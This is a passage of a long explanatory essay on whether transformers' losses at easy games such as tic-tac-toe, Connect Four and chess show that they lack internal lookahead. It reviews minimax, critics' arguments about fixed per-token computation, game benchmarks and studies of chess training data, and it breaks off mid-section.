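# Do failures on easy games show that transformers lack internal lookahead?

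## What looking ahead means in a game and in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. Such models write working computer programs, yet they have lost at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and other games that children play well. Some critics take the losses as a sign that a transformer cannot look ahead, that is, work out the moves to come and choose its own move accordingly. Yet some chess-playing transformers seem to have learned to look ahead without anyone building the ability in. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, describe two camps. One holds that a model that produces text token by token cannot carry out the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. The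 other points to models that write out long reasoning before they answer and do well at competitive programming, mathematics and strategic games. Other researchers blame the losses on scarce game data, an awkward way of writing down the board, or a poor prompt.

### Game trees and minimax

In a board game, looking ahead means considering positions further down the game tree. The tree starts at the current position and has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply to each of those moves, and so on until every branch ends in a finished game. One turn by one player is called a ply, which avoids the ambiguity of "move", since a chess move usually means one turn by each side. A position four plies down the tree arises after two turns by each player.

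Minimax is the standard rule for choosing a move from such a tree. It assumes that each side will pick its best reply at every later turn, and it works backwards from the finished games. In tic-tac-toe, give a game that O wins the value +1, a draw 0, and a game that X wins −1. Every earlier position *s* then takes its value *V*(*s*) from the positions *s′* one ply below it:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over at } s\\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if O is to move at } s\\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if X is to move at } s\end{cases}$$

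A computer can apply this rule to all of tic-tac-toe almost instantly, because the game has only 765 distinct positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Chess has far too many positions for that, so a chess program stops at some depth and uses an estimate of each position's value in place of the game's result. This estimate, called a static evaluation, is based on features the program can read directly from the board.

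### The corner trap

On a tic-tac-toe board with squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row, X holds 1 and 9, O holds 5, and it is O's turn.

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

O can play in any of six empty squares, but the board is symmetric, so there are only two distinct moves, a corner (3 or 7) or an edge (2, 4, 6 or 8). The table shows how play continues after one of each.

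| Ply | O takes corner 3 | O takes edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (O) | 3, threatening 7 | 2, threatening 8 |
| 2 (X) | 7, blocking, and threatening both 4 and 8 | 8, blocking, and threatening 7 |
| 3 (O) | 4, which leaves 8 open | 7, blocking, and threatening 3 |
| 4 (X) | 8, completing the bottom row: X wins | 3, blocking, and threatening 6 |
| 5 (O) | | 6, blocking, and threatening 4 |
| 6 (X) | | 4, blocking: the board is full, a draw |

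The corner move loses because it gives O two in a row, which forces X to block on 7, where X threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. O can block only one of them. The edge move also forces X to block, but on 8, where X makes only one threat, which O can block.

Minimax therefore assigns −1 to both corners and 0 to all four edges, and O plays an edge. Ten positions are enough to prove that playing 3 loses: those after O's move, X's reply on 7, each of O's four possible answers, and X's winning move against each answer. Eighteen more are enough to show that O can hold the draw by playing 2.

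The position is a good example because looking only one ply ahead favors the wrong move. Before O moves, X has four open lines: the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns. A corner closes two of them and an edge closes only one, while O's own open lines are the same either way. A player who scored each move by counting open lines, without considering X's reply, would take the corner and lose.

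### Three ways to find the edge

A player can reach the right move by searching the tree or by recalling it. This trap is well known and appears in introductions to the game, so a player or a language model could have stored the fact that O, with the centre against opposite corners, should take an edge. Using that fact requires no computation about the future, but it doesn't help in a position that differs by even one square.

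A local rule about double threats lies between the two. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, used a ranked list of such rules in a 1972 tic-tac-toe program: win if you can, block if you must, make a fork (two threats at once), stop the opponent's fork, and after that prefer the centre, then corners, then edges. Here X has two squares that would make a fork, 3 and 7, so the crude version of the fork-stopping rule, "occupy the fork square", still lets X make a fork. The full version tells O to make two in a row where X's forced block does not create a fork, which means playing an edge. The rule condenses lookahead that someone did earlier into a pattern that a player can check on the board.

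A network can play the whole game this way. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) reports a small network, not a transformer, that never loses at tic-tac-toe, whether it moves first or second and however its opponent replies. Its weights come from a written derivation, not from training. The basic component is a unit that computes max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2), where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 or 0. If they stand for "X on 7", "X on 9" and "8 is empty", the unit outputs 1 only when all three hold, meaning that X threatens to complete the bottom row. Further units detect forks similarly. Higher-ranked rules get much larger weights, so the final scores follow the ranking. The rules alone go wrong in 80 of the 4,520 unfinished positions, so the network stores the right move for each of those. The method lets the builder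 search the game exhaustively beforehand to find such exceptions, but the finished network does no search.

So we can't tell from O on square 2 how the player found it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) makes the same distinction for arithmetic. A giant table of memorised sums and a general addition algorithm give the same answers on the sums in the table, but only the algorithm works on new ones. We can tell little more from O on square 3, which could come from a search that stopped after one ply, the crude fork rule, or a perfect search of a misread board.

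### From a board to one token

A language model must be given the board as text. For their own game, Chen and colleagues wrote each row as a string of piece letters, with a number for each run of empty squares and a slash between rows. In that notation, the trap position is X2/1O1/2X. A program called a tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which may not line up with the squares.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, which works as that position's running state. In the 32-layer language model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through the layers in order, and every layer adds something to them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

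$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state of one token after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from the two halves of the layer. The MHA term comes from attention, which moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and it adds a mix of their contents in proportion to the weights. Attention could, for instance, bring "X on 1" and "X on 9" together in one place. The FFN term comes from a feed-forward step that works on each token's vector separately and can compute something new from what attention has gathered there, much as the hand-built unit above combines three facts into a threat.

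A layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The layers run in sequence, so layer 12 can use what layer 11 computed but not the reverse. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can each build on the one before.

Only the last token has access to the whole text, so the model uses that token's final vector to predict the next one. It converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the prompt ends with "O takes square", most of the probability should fall on the digits. The software running the model then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

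A language model produces one token per forward pass, which is one run from the first layer to the last. When the model answers with only "2", any lookahead has to happen inside that pass. This is called internal lookahead. Some layer would have to compute that X answers 3 with 7, and later layers would have to use this result to lower the score of "3". The second step is necessary because a network might carry information about a future move without using it.

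To generate a longer answer, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which is why engineers call these models autoregressive. The model can therefore write down intermediate reasoning, such as "if I take 3, X takes 7 and threatens 4 and 8", and every later pass can read it as input. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of passes, but it does not remove all need for internal lookahead. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a study of small transformers on path-finding problems, points out that the model still has to choose each next step, and that in the worst case it can avoid a wrong turn only by searching within a single pass.

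Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, contains a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as one token. Each square can attend to every other square. The transformer is a policy network, meaning that it maps a position directly to a probability for every legal move in a single pass. It writes no intermediate steps, so any lookahead it does is internal.

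### Following one line and comparing several

Players use "looking ahead" for two different activities. One is following a single line of play, such as O takes 3, X takes 7, O takes 4, X wins on 8. The other is comparing lines, as minimax does. From here on, "search" means comparing lines.

In the trap, following the line above is enough for O to reject square 3, but to find a better move O must also follow a line from 2. O can also be misled by imagining a poor reply from X. If O takes 3 and X answers on 2, O wins by completing the diagonal on 7, so along that line the corner looks excellent. A single line can be trusted only if the replies in it are the best ones, and finding the best reply requires comparing X's possible replies. Chen and colleagues measure depth and breadth separately in the reasoning that models write out. Depth is the largest number of plies a model looks ahead, and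 breadth is the number of candidate first moves it considers.

Researchers studying Leela draw the same distinction. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents its own following move, two plies after the one it is choosing, and that disturbing this representation changes the choice. They note as a limitation that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several, "what one might call *search*". Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this question using 609 puzzles that offer an alternative line. When he corrupted the network's information about the squares in one line, it often switched to the other. This is decent evidence that more than one branch affects the decision, but it does not show that the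 network does anything like minimax over them.

### Four claims in one argument

When someone concludes from a lost game that "transformers can't look ahead", the sentence can carry any of four meanings:

- The architecture cannot represent lookahead. No setting of the weights would compute it.
- Training does not find lookahead, even if suitable weights exist.
- This model did not learn lookahead for this game.
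- This test did not draw out a lookahead that the model has.

Each of these claims predicts that the model loses the game, so losing doesn't show which claim is true. If the architecture claim is true, the claims about training and about this model are also true, but neither of those implies the architecture claim. Unlike the others, the claim about the test implies that the model can look ahead.

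If the architecture claim means that transformers cannot choose the right moves, it is false for any finite game. Garrido Merchán points out that a table with one stored entry per position is a feed-forward network, so weights for perfect play always exist, though the network would be absurdly large. The more interesting claim is that a transformer of realistic size cannot compute future moves. That claim needs a mathematical limit to support it, because a single transformer that looks ahead refutes the claim that no transformer can. Jenner and colleagues offer Leela as such a transformer, but caution that their results do not allow immediate conclusions about language models.

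Theorists have shown that a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle simulate any computer program. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* notes that this leaves open whether training would find the right weights. In the paper's experiment, the answer depended heavily on the training data. A small transformer trained on path-finding problems failed on long searches when they were rare in the training mix, but the same design was almost always right when trained on equal numbers of long and short searches. A claim that training does not find the right weights is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training.

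The most modest of the three denials is that a particular model does not look ahead in a particular game. Good play does not settle this claim either, because the model might be playing from memory. Chen and colleagues avoided chess and Go for this reason, as both are very common in training text.

A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Psychologists separate competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models and list several things that can make performance fall short of competence, namely task demands unrelated to the ability being tested, a limit on how much the model may compute before it answers, and interference from a competing mechanism inside the network. Having to guess an unstated numbering scheme would be a demand of the first kind. Programmers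 often count from 0, and on a board numbered 0 to 8, square 3 is the left-hand edge, a move that draws. A scorer who counts from 1 would record the same "3" as falling into the trap.

Interference has been documented in Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. Lookahead still worked in these positions, because the network represented the later moves of the winning line and those representations influenced its output. Late layers then shifted the choice towards safer-looking moves. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Because they selected puzzles whose solution appeared in an intermediate layer, these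 figures don't show how often a language model that loses at tic-tac-toe has calculated correctly internally.

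## The case that easy-game failures show missing lookahead

The argument from a lost game to the conclusion that transformers lack internal lookahead has five steps, and the rival explanations conflict with different steps.

| Step | Who rejects it, and why |
|---|---|
| The game demands search. | Anyone who points out that memory or a few stored rules can also produce perfect tic-tac-toe |
| The model plays the game badly. | No rival position, though the strongest models tested in 2026 play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly |
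| A model able to search would play it well. | Those who blame the prompt, the board notation or the decoding: the model has the ability and the test hides it |
| So this model cannot search. | Nobody who accepts the two steps above it |
| So transformers cannot search. | Those who blame scarce game data: the same design would learn the game from more examples. Also those who study chess networks: some transformers already look ahead |

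The argument depends mainly on the claim that a model able to search would have played well. Its first step, that the game requires search, matters less. A model that loses at tic-tac-toe has neither searched well nor recalled the right move, so the loss is evidence against its ability to search even if the game doesn't require it. Whether the game requires search matters when a model wins, since it may have played from memory.

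The last step needs its own argument, because one model's failure generalizes to other transformers only if all transformers share its cause. The best-known critics do propose such a cause, but none of them derived it from tic-tac-toe.

### A fixed budget for every token

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, calls the reasoning of language models very primitive because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". If one forward pass takes *c* operations and the answer has *T* tokens, the model uses *c* × *T* operations, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. A model that replies with a single digit therefore does the same amount of computation on the empty tic-tac-toe board, where every opening move leads to a draw with best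 play, as on the corner trap, where the wrong move loses.

LeCun contrasts language models with human chess players. A strong player can beat a novice by recognising patterns, but against an equal considers many options, and does better with time to think than in blitz. Psychologists call the quick mode System 1 and the deliberate mode System 2, and LeCun argues that language models have only System 1.

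Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, give the same reason and add an example from logic. No procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic, because the search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. A model asked such a question still answers yes or no in the usual time, so, they argue, it can't be working the answer out in any principled way.

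The argument holds for problems of unlimited size, because for any *c* some game tree is too big. But it is weakest for the smallest games. Checking ten positions is enough to prove that the corner loses, and the argument doesn't show that a network with billions of parameters lacks the budget for that. With a fixed budget, a model should cope with small trees and fail on large ones. If a model fails on tic-tac-toe, either its budget for lookahead is extremely small or something else caused the failure.

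### Whether writing more tokens helps

The obvious reply is that a model can write more tokens, which raises *T*. LeCun accepts that computation grows with the length of the answer, but he thinks long answers tend to go wrong. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the set of reasonable ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that the answer is still on track after *n* tokens is

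$$(1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of making no errors in 100 tokens is about 37%. LeCun himself calls independence a very strong assumption. It fails for a model that can backtrack, meaning it can notice a bad line and abandon it.

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that models can do this, citing their own experiments on graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking a colouring than at producing one. When it criticised its own attempts, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. For games, this objection is more serious than the fixed budget, because a model that can't tell a won position from a lost one gains nothing by writing out and comparing lines of play. The group also regards prompts that ask for step-by-step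 reasoning as changing the question, and reports that they did little to improve planning.

The writer Rohit Krishnan raises a third worry, which he calls goal drift, in *What can LLMs never do?* (Krishnan, 2024). He argues that the model starts from scratch with another single pass for every token, and that over many steps it loses track of where to direct its attention. Unlike with LeCun's accumulating errors, the individual steps may be fine even though the model is no longer working toward the original aim.

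LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said, "There's no search in a pure LLM." He added that some systems, which he doesn't consider pure language models, do search by having a language model generate many candidate sequences and a separate network rate them and pick the best. He compares these systems to chess and Go programs, which use one component to propose moves and another to evaluate the results so that they can prune an exponentially growing tree.

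No game result could refute him on this definition, because any system found to search would no longer count as pure. Reasoning models, which now play these games best, don't fit either of his categories well. They write a long chain of thought before answering but have no second network grading the branches.

### Evidence from planning and cellular automata

Kambhampati and colleagues also found behavioural evidence. They gave language models problems like those used in competitions for planning programs and checked every plan automatically. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal.

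Their test with renamed Blocksworld problems is stronger evidence. Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks into a required arrangement. Claude 3 Opus did best on the original version, solving 356 of 600 problems without an example to copy. The group then gave the actions and objects misleading names, which doesn't affect an ordinary planning program because the structure of the problem stays the same. Claude 3 Opus solved none of the 600, and GPT-4 fell from 210 to 1. They conclude that the models were doing approximate retrieval, meaning they assembled something close to plans they had seen. The drop shows that these models depended on familiar wording, but it doesn't show what a differently trained transformer could do.

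Krishnan tested transformers on cellular automata because he wanted a task where failure couldn't be blamed on missing knowledge. In a cellular automaton, a simple fixed rule determines the next state of each cell in a row or grid from its current state and those of its neighbours. He fine-tuned a GPT model on one-dimensional automata with 32 cells, and it learned them. It then failed on rows of 64 and 96 cells, so what it had learned was tied to the training length. It also failed on Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, even on an 8 × 8 grid, as did the small transformers he trained from scratch. His explanation is that the model tries to predict the entire output at once and can't stop partway to check its work.

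Krishnan separates problems that models fail because the training data lacks them from problems they fail because of how they are built, and says that failures that seem to come from how a model is built are often due to missing data. His own experiment may be an example. A reader commenting on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, linked to a small transformer, published three months after the essay, that runs the Game of Life with one attention layer and a single attention head. If the reader is right, Krishnan's failure was one of training, and a determined person's repeated failure to train a network for a task is poor evidence that no such network exists. The essay also describes how the programmer Victor Taelin declared that GPT models would never solve a certain symbol puzzle and offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong. Someone claimed the money within a day.

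By the end of 2025 Krishnan had come to describe written reasoning as "a form of search". In *Epicycles All The Way Down* (2025) he thinks the core problem remains, because a model learns its patterns of reasoning from data, as it learns everything else, and can pick up an imitation of the right method. A critic with this view expects a model's search to be unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't search at all.

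### Why easy games look like the cleanest test

Critics like easy games because they seem to rule out other explanations for a loss. A child can learn the rules of tic-tac-toe in minutes, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain losing, and the full rules fit in a short prompt. Every move can also be graded correctly, which is why Rada and Lisý (2026) chose such games in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. The rules determine who won, and a solver can check whether each move was optimal, so no second language model has to act as judge. Finally, a player who ignores the opponent's replies soon loses.

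Missing lookahead is a more appealing explanation when the model is strong at other tasks. If a model solves competition mathematics and then loses a game that a six-year-old can draw, a specific missing ability seems a better explanation than general weakness.

The drawback of easy games is that a model can memorise them. To get around this, researchers since 2025 have tested language models on invented games that nobody has written about and on disguised versions of familiar ones, with different results.

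### Random opponents and invented games

*Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) tested four OpenAI models against an opponent that moved at random. The model always went first, and it received the rules and the current board drawn in text characters, with no example games. At tic-tac-toe, GPT-3.5 won 53% of its games at its best setting, GPT-4 77% and GPT-4o 92%. A minimax player wins 99.6% against the same opponent. At Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns to line up four, the three models won between 76% and 80%, with almost no improvement from the oldest to the newest. All of them missed winning moves and failed to block.

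Two features of the study limit what a critic can conclude from it. First, the results depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. GPT-4o won 50% of its tic-tac-toe games at temperature 0 and 92% at 0.5. The network was the same at both settings, so one of these figures is a poor measure of what it could do. At temperature 0 the models played deterministically, so they could repeat the same mistake game after game. Second, Carvalho and colleagues did not prompt for a chain of thought, which they list as a limitation. The models therefore wrote out little or no reasoning, which makes the results more relevant to internal lookahead than those of most later studies, though they are also the most out of date.

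Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on *TTT-Bench*, a set of 412 questions that ask for the best next move in one of four games. One is ordinary tic-tac-toe, and they describe the other three as new. The first of these uses two grids that share a column. In the second, played on two cubes that share a face, a player wins by placing four stickers on one plane. In the third, played on a 5 × 5 grid, a player wins by forming a small square with four stones. They kept only positions in which the right move wins at once, blocks an immediate win or makes a fork. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest models. Its last two rows give their published scores on two mathematics tests, MATH 500 (high-school problems) and AIME 2024 (much harder competition problems).

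| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 79.6 | 88.9 |
| Two grids | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| Two cubes | 52.2 | 58.9 |
| Squares | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| MATH 500 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Across all the models in the study, most of them much smaller, the average score on the games was 41 points lower than on MATH 500 and 5 points lower than on AIME 2024. Critics quote the larger gap. I would be wary of both, because percentage scores on different tests aren't directly comparable.

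The low scores in the cube game are harder to dismiss. A winning move takes one ply of lookahead, a block takes two, and a fork takes three (the move, the opponent's block and the win that is left). Reasoning models that could write as much as they needed still missed over 40% of these moves. However, the model must also work out from a verbal description which corners share a face, so a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding the board.

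### Nim, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four in 2026

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý published tests of nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by expected ability. They set reasoning effort to high wherever the provider offered the choice. Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against each opponent and went first in half of them. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a short calculation on the pile sizes gives the best move.

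The top-tier models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2. Against a perfect minimax opponent at tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games, GPT-5.4 drew 96 and GLM-5.2 drew 91. At Nim, each won all 50 games that were winnable from the starting position. The second step of the critics' argument, that the model plays badly, is no longer true of these models at these games.

Most of the smaller models also made mistakes at tic-tac-toe, between four and twelve per hundred moves, counting only positions where a mistake was possible. But some losses came from illegal or unreadable moves rather than bad plans. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, ended 23 of its 100 games against one opponent this way.

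In Connect Four, three top-tier models each played ten games against a Monte Carlo tree search program, which estimates how good a move is by playing out many random games from the resulting position. The program had a budget of 5,000 simulations, which makes it strong but not perfect. None of the models won a game against it, though each had beaten a random opponent ten times out of ten. They made an average of 10.3 moves of their own before losing, whereas perfect play by both sides lasts until move 41, or at least 20 moves each. With only ten games per model, the 95% interval for each model's win rate extends to 28%, but thirty games without a win leave little doubt that the program was stronger.

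Rada and Lisý infer from the short games that the models went wrong in the opening. They may be right, but a game's length does not show when the losing mistake happened, since a player can open soundly and then miss a double threat on the eighth move. For Connect Four, they report win rates and game lengths but do not grade each move, so the first error could be almost anywhere.

They also disguised tic-tac-toe, but this hurt models far less than disguising Blocksworld did. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. The numbers fit on a 3 × 3 grid in which every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, so the game tree is the same as that of tic-tac-toe. Another version adds 5 to each number, and a third tells a story about crossing a river in three jumps. The top models played about as well in every version. Some weaker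 ones did worse, with GPT-5 nano dropping from 88% optimal moves to 79% with the shifted numbers, but none fell as far as Claude 3 Opus did on Blocksworld, from 356 solved problems to none.

A model that recognises the disguised game might still rely on memory. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the shifted numbers, and it still chose an optimal move 99% of the time. As Rada and Lisý say, a model can recognise a game without mentioning it, so this only suggests that the model wasn't relying on memory. Still, approximate retrieval now seems to describe the models of 2024 better than newer ones, at least for games this small.

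### When the failures move to a harder game

Without tic-tac-toe, a critic can still use Connect Four, but the argument needs a different premise. It is reasonable to expect any model that can search to play tic-tac-toe well, because the whole game tree is tiny. Connect Four allows up to seven moves per turn, so four plies of lookahead cover up to 2,401 lines and eight plies cover up to nearly 5.8 million. A player who searches four plies carefully will lose to one who sees further. The premise must therefore be that a model able to search *deeply enough* would win, and losses then show only that these models do not search as well as a program running thousands of simulated games. Many adults would also lose to that program, even though they can look ahead.

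With Connect Four, the test also loses the appeal of a striking contrast between child and machine, because a child can learn the rules in minutes but can't play perfectly.

The critics can still point to how the models lost. The models had room to write out long lines of play, yet they lost quickly to an opponent that makes mistakes. They also moved first in half of the games, and the first player can always win with correct play. These losses fit fairly well with LeCun's view that models match patterns fluently but fail when a problem needs real calculation. They fit about as well with a model that searches a little and stops too soon, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues found in written reasoning.

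Rada and Lisý's results can't separate internal lookahead from written lookahead, because their models reasoned in writing. A loss counts against both together. A draw at tic-tac-toe doesn't count against the critics' main claim, which is about the single forward pass, since the model may have done all its calculating in its written reasoning.

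## The case that scarce game data explains the failures

Critics conclude from one model's losses that all transformers lack internal lookahead. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model lost because it had hardly ever seen the game played. Supporters of this explanation hold that a language model plays a game well when its training text contains many complete games in a consistent notation, and badly otherwise. Chess players have written down their games for centuries and post millions of them online, but hardly anyone records a game of tic-tac-toe, so a model may rarely have seen a complete one.

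The claim that scarce game data explains the failures has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that training on more recorded games leads to better moves. Critics can accept this, because a system that only imitates would also improve with more examples. The strong version, which would refute the critics, is that a lack of data is the only cause of the failures, so the same network would stop losing if it were trained on enough games.

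### How much recorded chess there is

Chess games are usually recorded in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain list of moves that begins, for example, "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data in *The Chess Transformer* (2020) included KingBase, an archive of 2.19 million PGN games between strong players. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games, to estimate which positions language models have seen. The total is much larger when amateur games are included. The chess model in *CHSM8* (2026) trained on 1.07 billion games, or 78 billion positions.

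None of these works counts recorded games of tic-tac-toe or Connect Four, so the claim that such records are comparatively scarce is a plausible guess. The web has a lot of writing about tic-tac-toe, such as strategy guides and programming exercises, but most of it explains the game without recording actual games.

### Chess as a list of moves

The best-known support for the data explanation comes from a thread by the programmer Grant Slatton (2023). He had earlier tried to make GPT-4 play chess using detailed prompts, board descriptions and a chain of thought, but it lost badly to an engine that looked one ply ahead. He then tried GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a then-new OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. He formatted the prompt as the PGN record of a grandmaster game and let the model supply the next move.

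The model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting of about 1700 Elo and lost respectably at about 2000, so Slatton put its strength at around 1800. Elo is the standard rating scale for chess. A player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R'$ can expect to score

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R'-R)/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 400-point advantage is worth about 91%. Another user had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and reported that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. That leaves about 24 illegal moves, or one for every seven or eight games. A third gave away pieces and made awkward moves to create positions that the model was unlikely to know, and it still made no illegal move in that game.

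Slatton observed that in games the model lost, it would make a bad move and then correctly predict the reply with which Stockfish exploited it. The model could find the refutation once the bad move was on the board, but it had not used that refutation to reject the move one ply earlier. Slatton didn't say how often this happened, but it is what we would expect from a model that has learned a great deal about chess and calculates little. He thought that adding "a tiny bit of search" might lift the model above 2000.

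OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Linking that cutoff to Slatton's 1800 figure requires the reasonable inference that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on the same games, since the paper's statement is about GPT-4. The statement also creates a problem for the data explanation, because GPT-4, the model whose chess data OpenAI confirms, lost to the one-ply engine. Slatton blamed the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

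A smaller experiment shows the effect of training on game records without this uncertainty. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained two small GPT-style networks on PGN text, with one character per token. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, won 64% of its games against the weakest Stockfish setting, roughly 1300 Elo. The smaller one, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, won 46%. Because the researchers had the whole training set, they could check whether the network was repeating memorized games. In a random sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

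Pleiss and colleagues found much the same limit in the master games. They simulated 50 games by choosing each move from an engine's top three, and new positions began to appear after about move nine. Memorizing even millions of games would therefore cover only the early moves of a new one, so a model that plays a whole game at a rating of 1800 must have learned something more general. That could be lookahead or a large stock of patterns, and the data explanation is consistent with either.

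### Away from the recorded positions

If models depend on recorded games, their play should get worse as positions become less like anything on record. Pleiss and colleagues tested this with 1,500 chess positions in three sets of 500:

- Opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the master games.
- Positions that arise after ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database.
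- Boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name one move and briefly justify it. The table gives the percentage of answers that were illegal moves.

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
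| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. (The GPT rows use the move that each model gave as start and target squares, and the last two rows use standard chess notation. The trend was the same in both notations.)

The quality of the legal moves fell too. Pleiss and colleagues measured it in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) by comparing Stockfish's evaluations before and after each move. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 26 centipawns per legal move in the openings, 292 after random moves and 537 on the random boards, where its legal moves were no better than legal moves picked at random.

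This fits the data explanation well, but the three sets differ in more than familiarity. The side to move is in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must deal with it at once, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards came in positions with a check. Without those positions, the illegal-move rate still rose, though less steeply. For GPT-4o, it went from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random boards. Claude's 72% is also inflated, because 200 of its 500 answers began with free-form reasoning, against instructions, and reached a length limit. Without those answers, its rate is 54.3%.

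The random boards may also be harder for any player. Even Leela Chess Zero, searching for two seconds per move, lost an average of 4 to 54 centipawns, depending on the set. Pleiss and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of missing data from that of these other differences. They put more weight on the illegal moves because the rules are the same on every board.

The illegal moves are better evidence about internal lookahead than the poor ones. A move that leaves the king in check is illegal because the opponent could capture the king next turn, so spotting it takes about the shortest lookahead in chess. A network that worked out the opponent's replies from the board would spot such moves equally well on strange and familiar boards. So the study supports the modest version of the data claim and, for these models at low reasoning settings, much of the critics' case.

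Pleiss and colleagues go further and suggest, based on the gain per token, that chain-of-thought reasoning mainly amplifies memory. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on the openings, 85% after random moves and 65% on the random boards. Divided by the tokens used, the improvement was 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on the openings but only 3.8% on the random boards. That comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-5 used an average of 3,400 tokens on an opening position and 11,800 on one that followed random moves, so even flawless play on the latter would have scored only 8.5% per 1,000 tokens. The total reductions point the other way, since reasoning helped most after random moves, on positions that don't appear in the database, and removed every illegal move there.

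### Plenty of chess data, poor chess

Chess records are easy to find, so if game data were enough for good play, most language models would play decent chess. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Before each move, the model could request a text diagram of the board and a list of legal moves, but it did not receive the earlier moves of the game.

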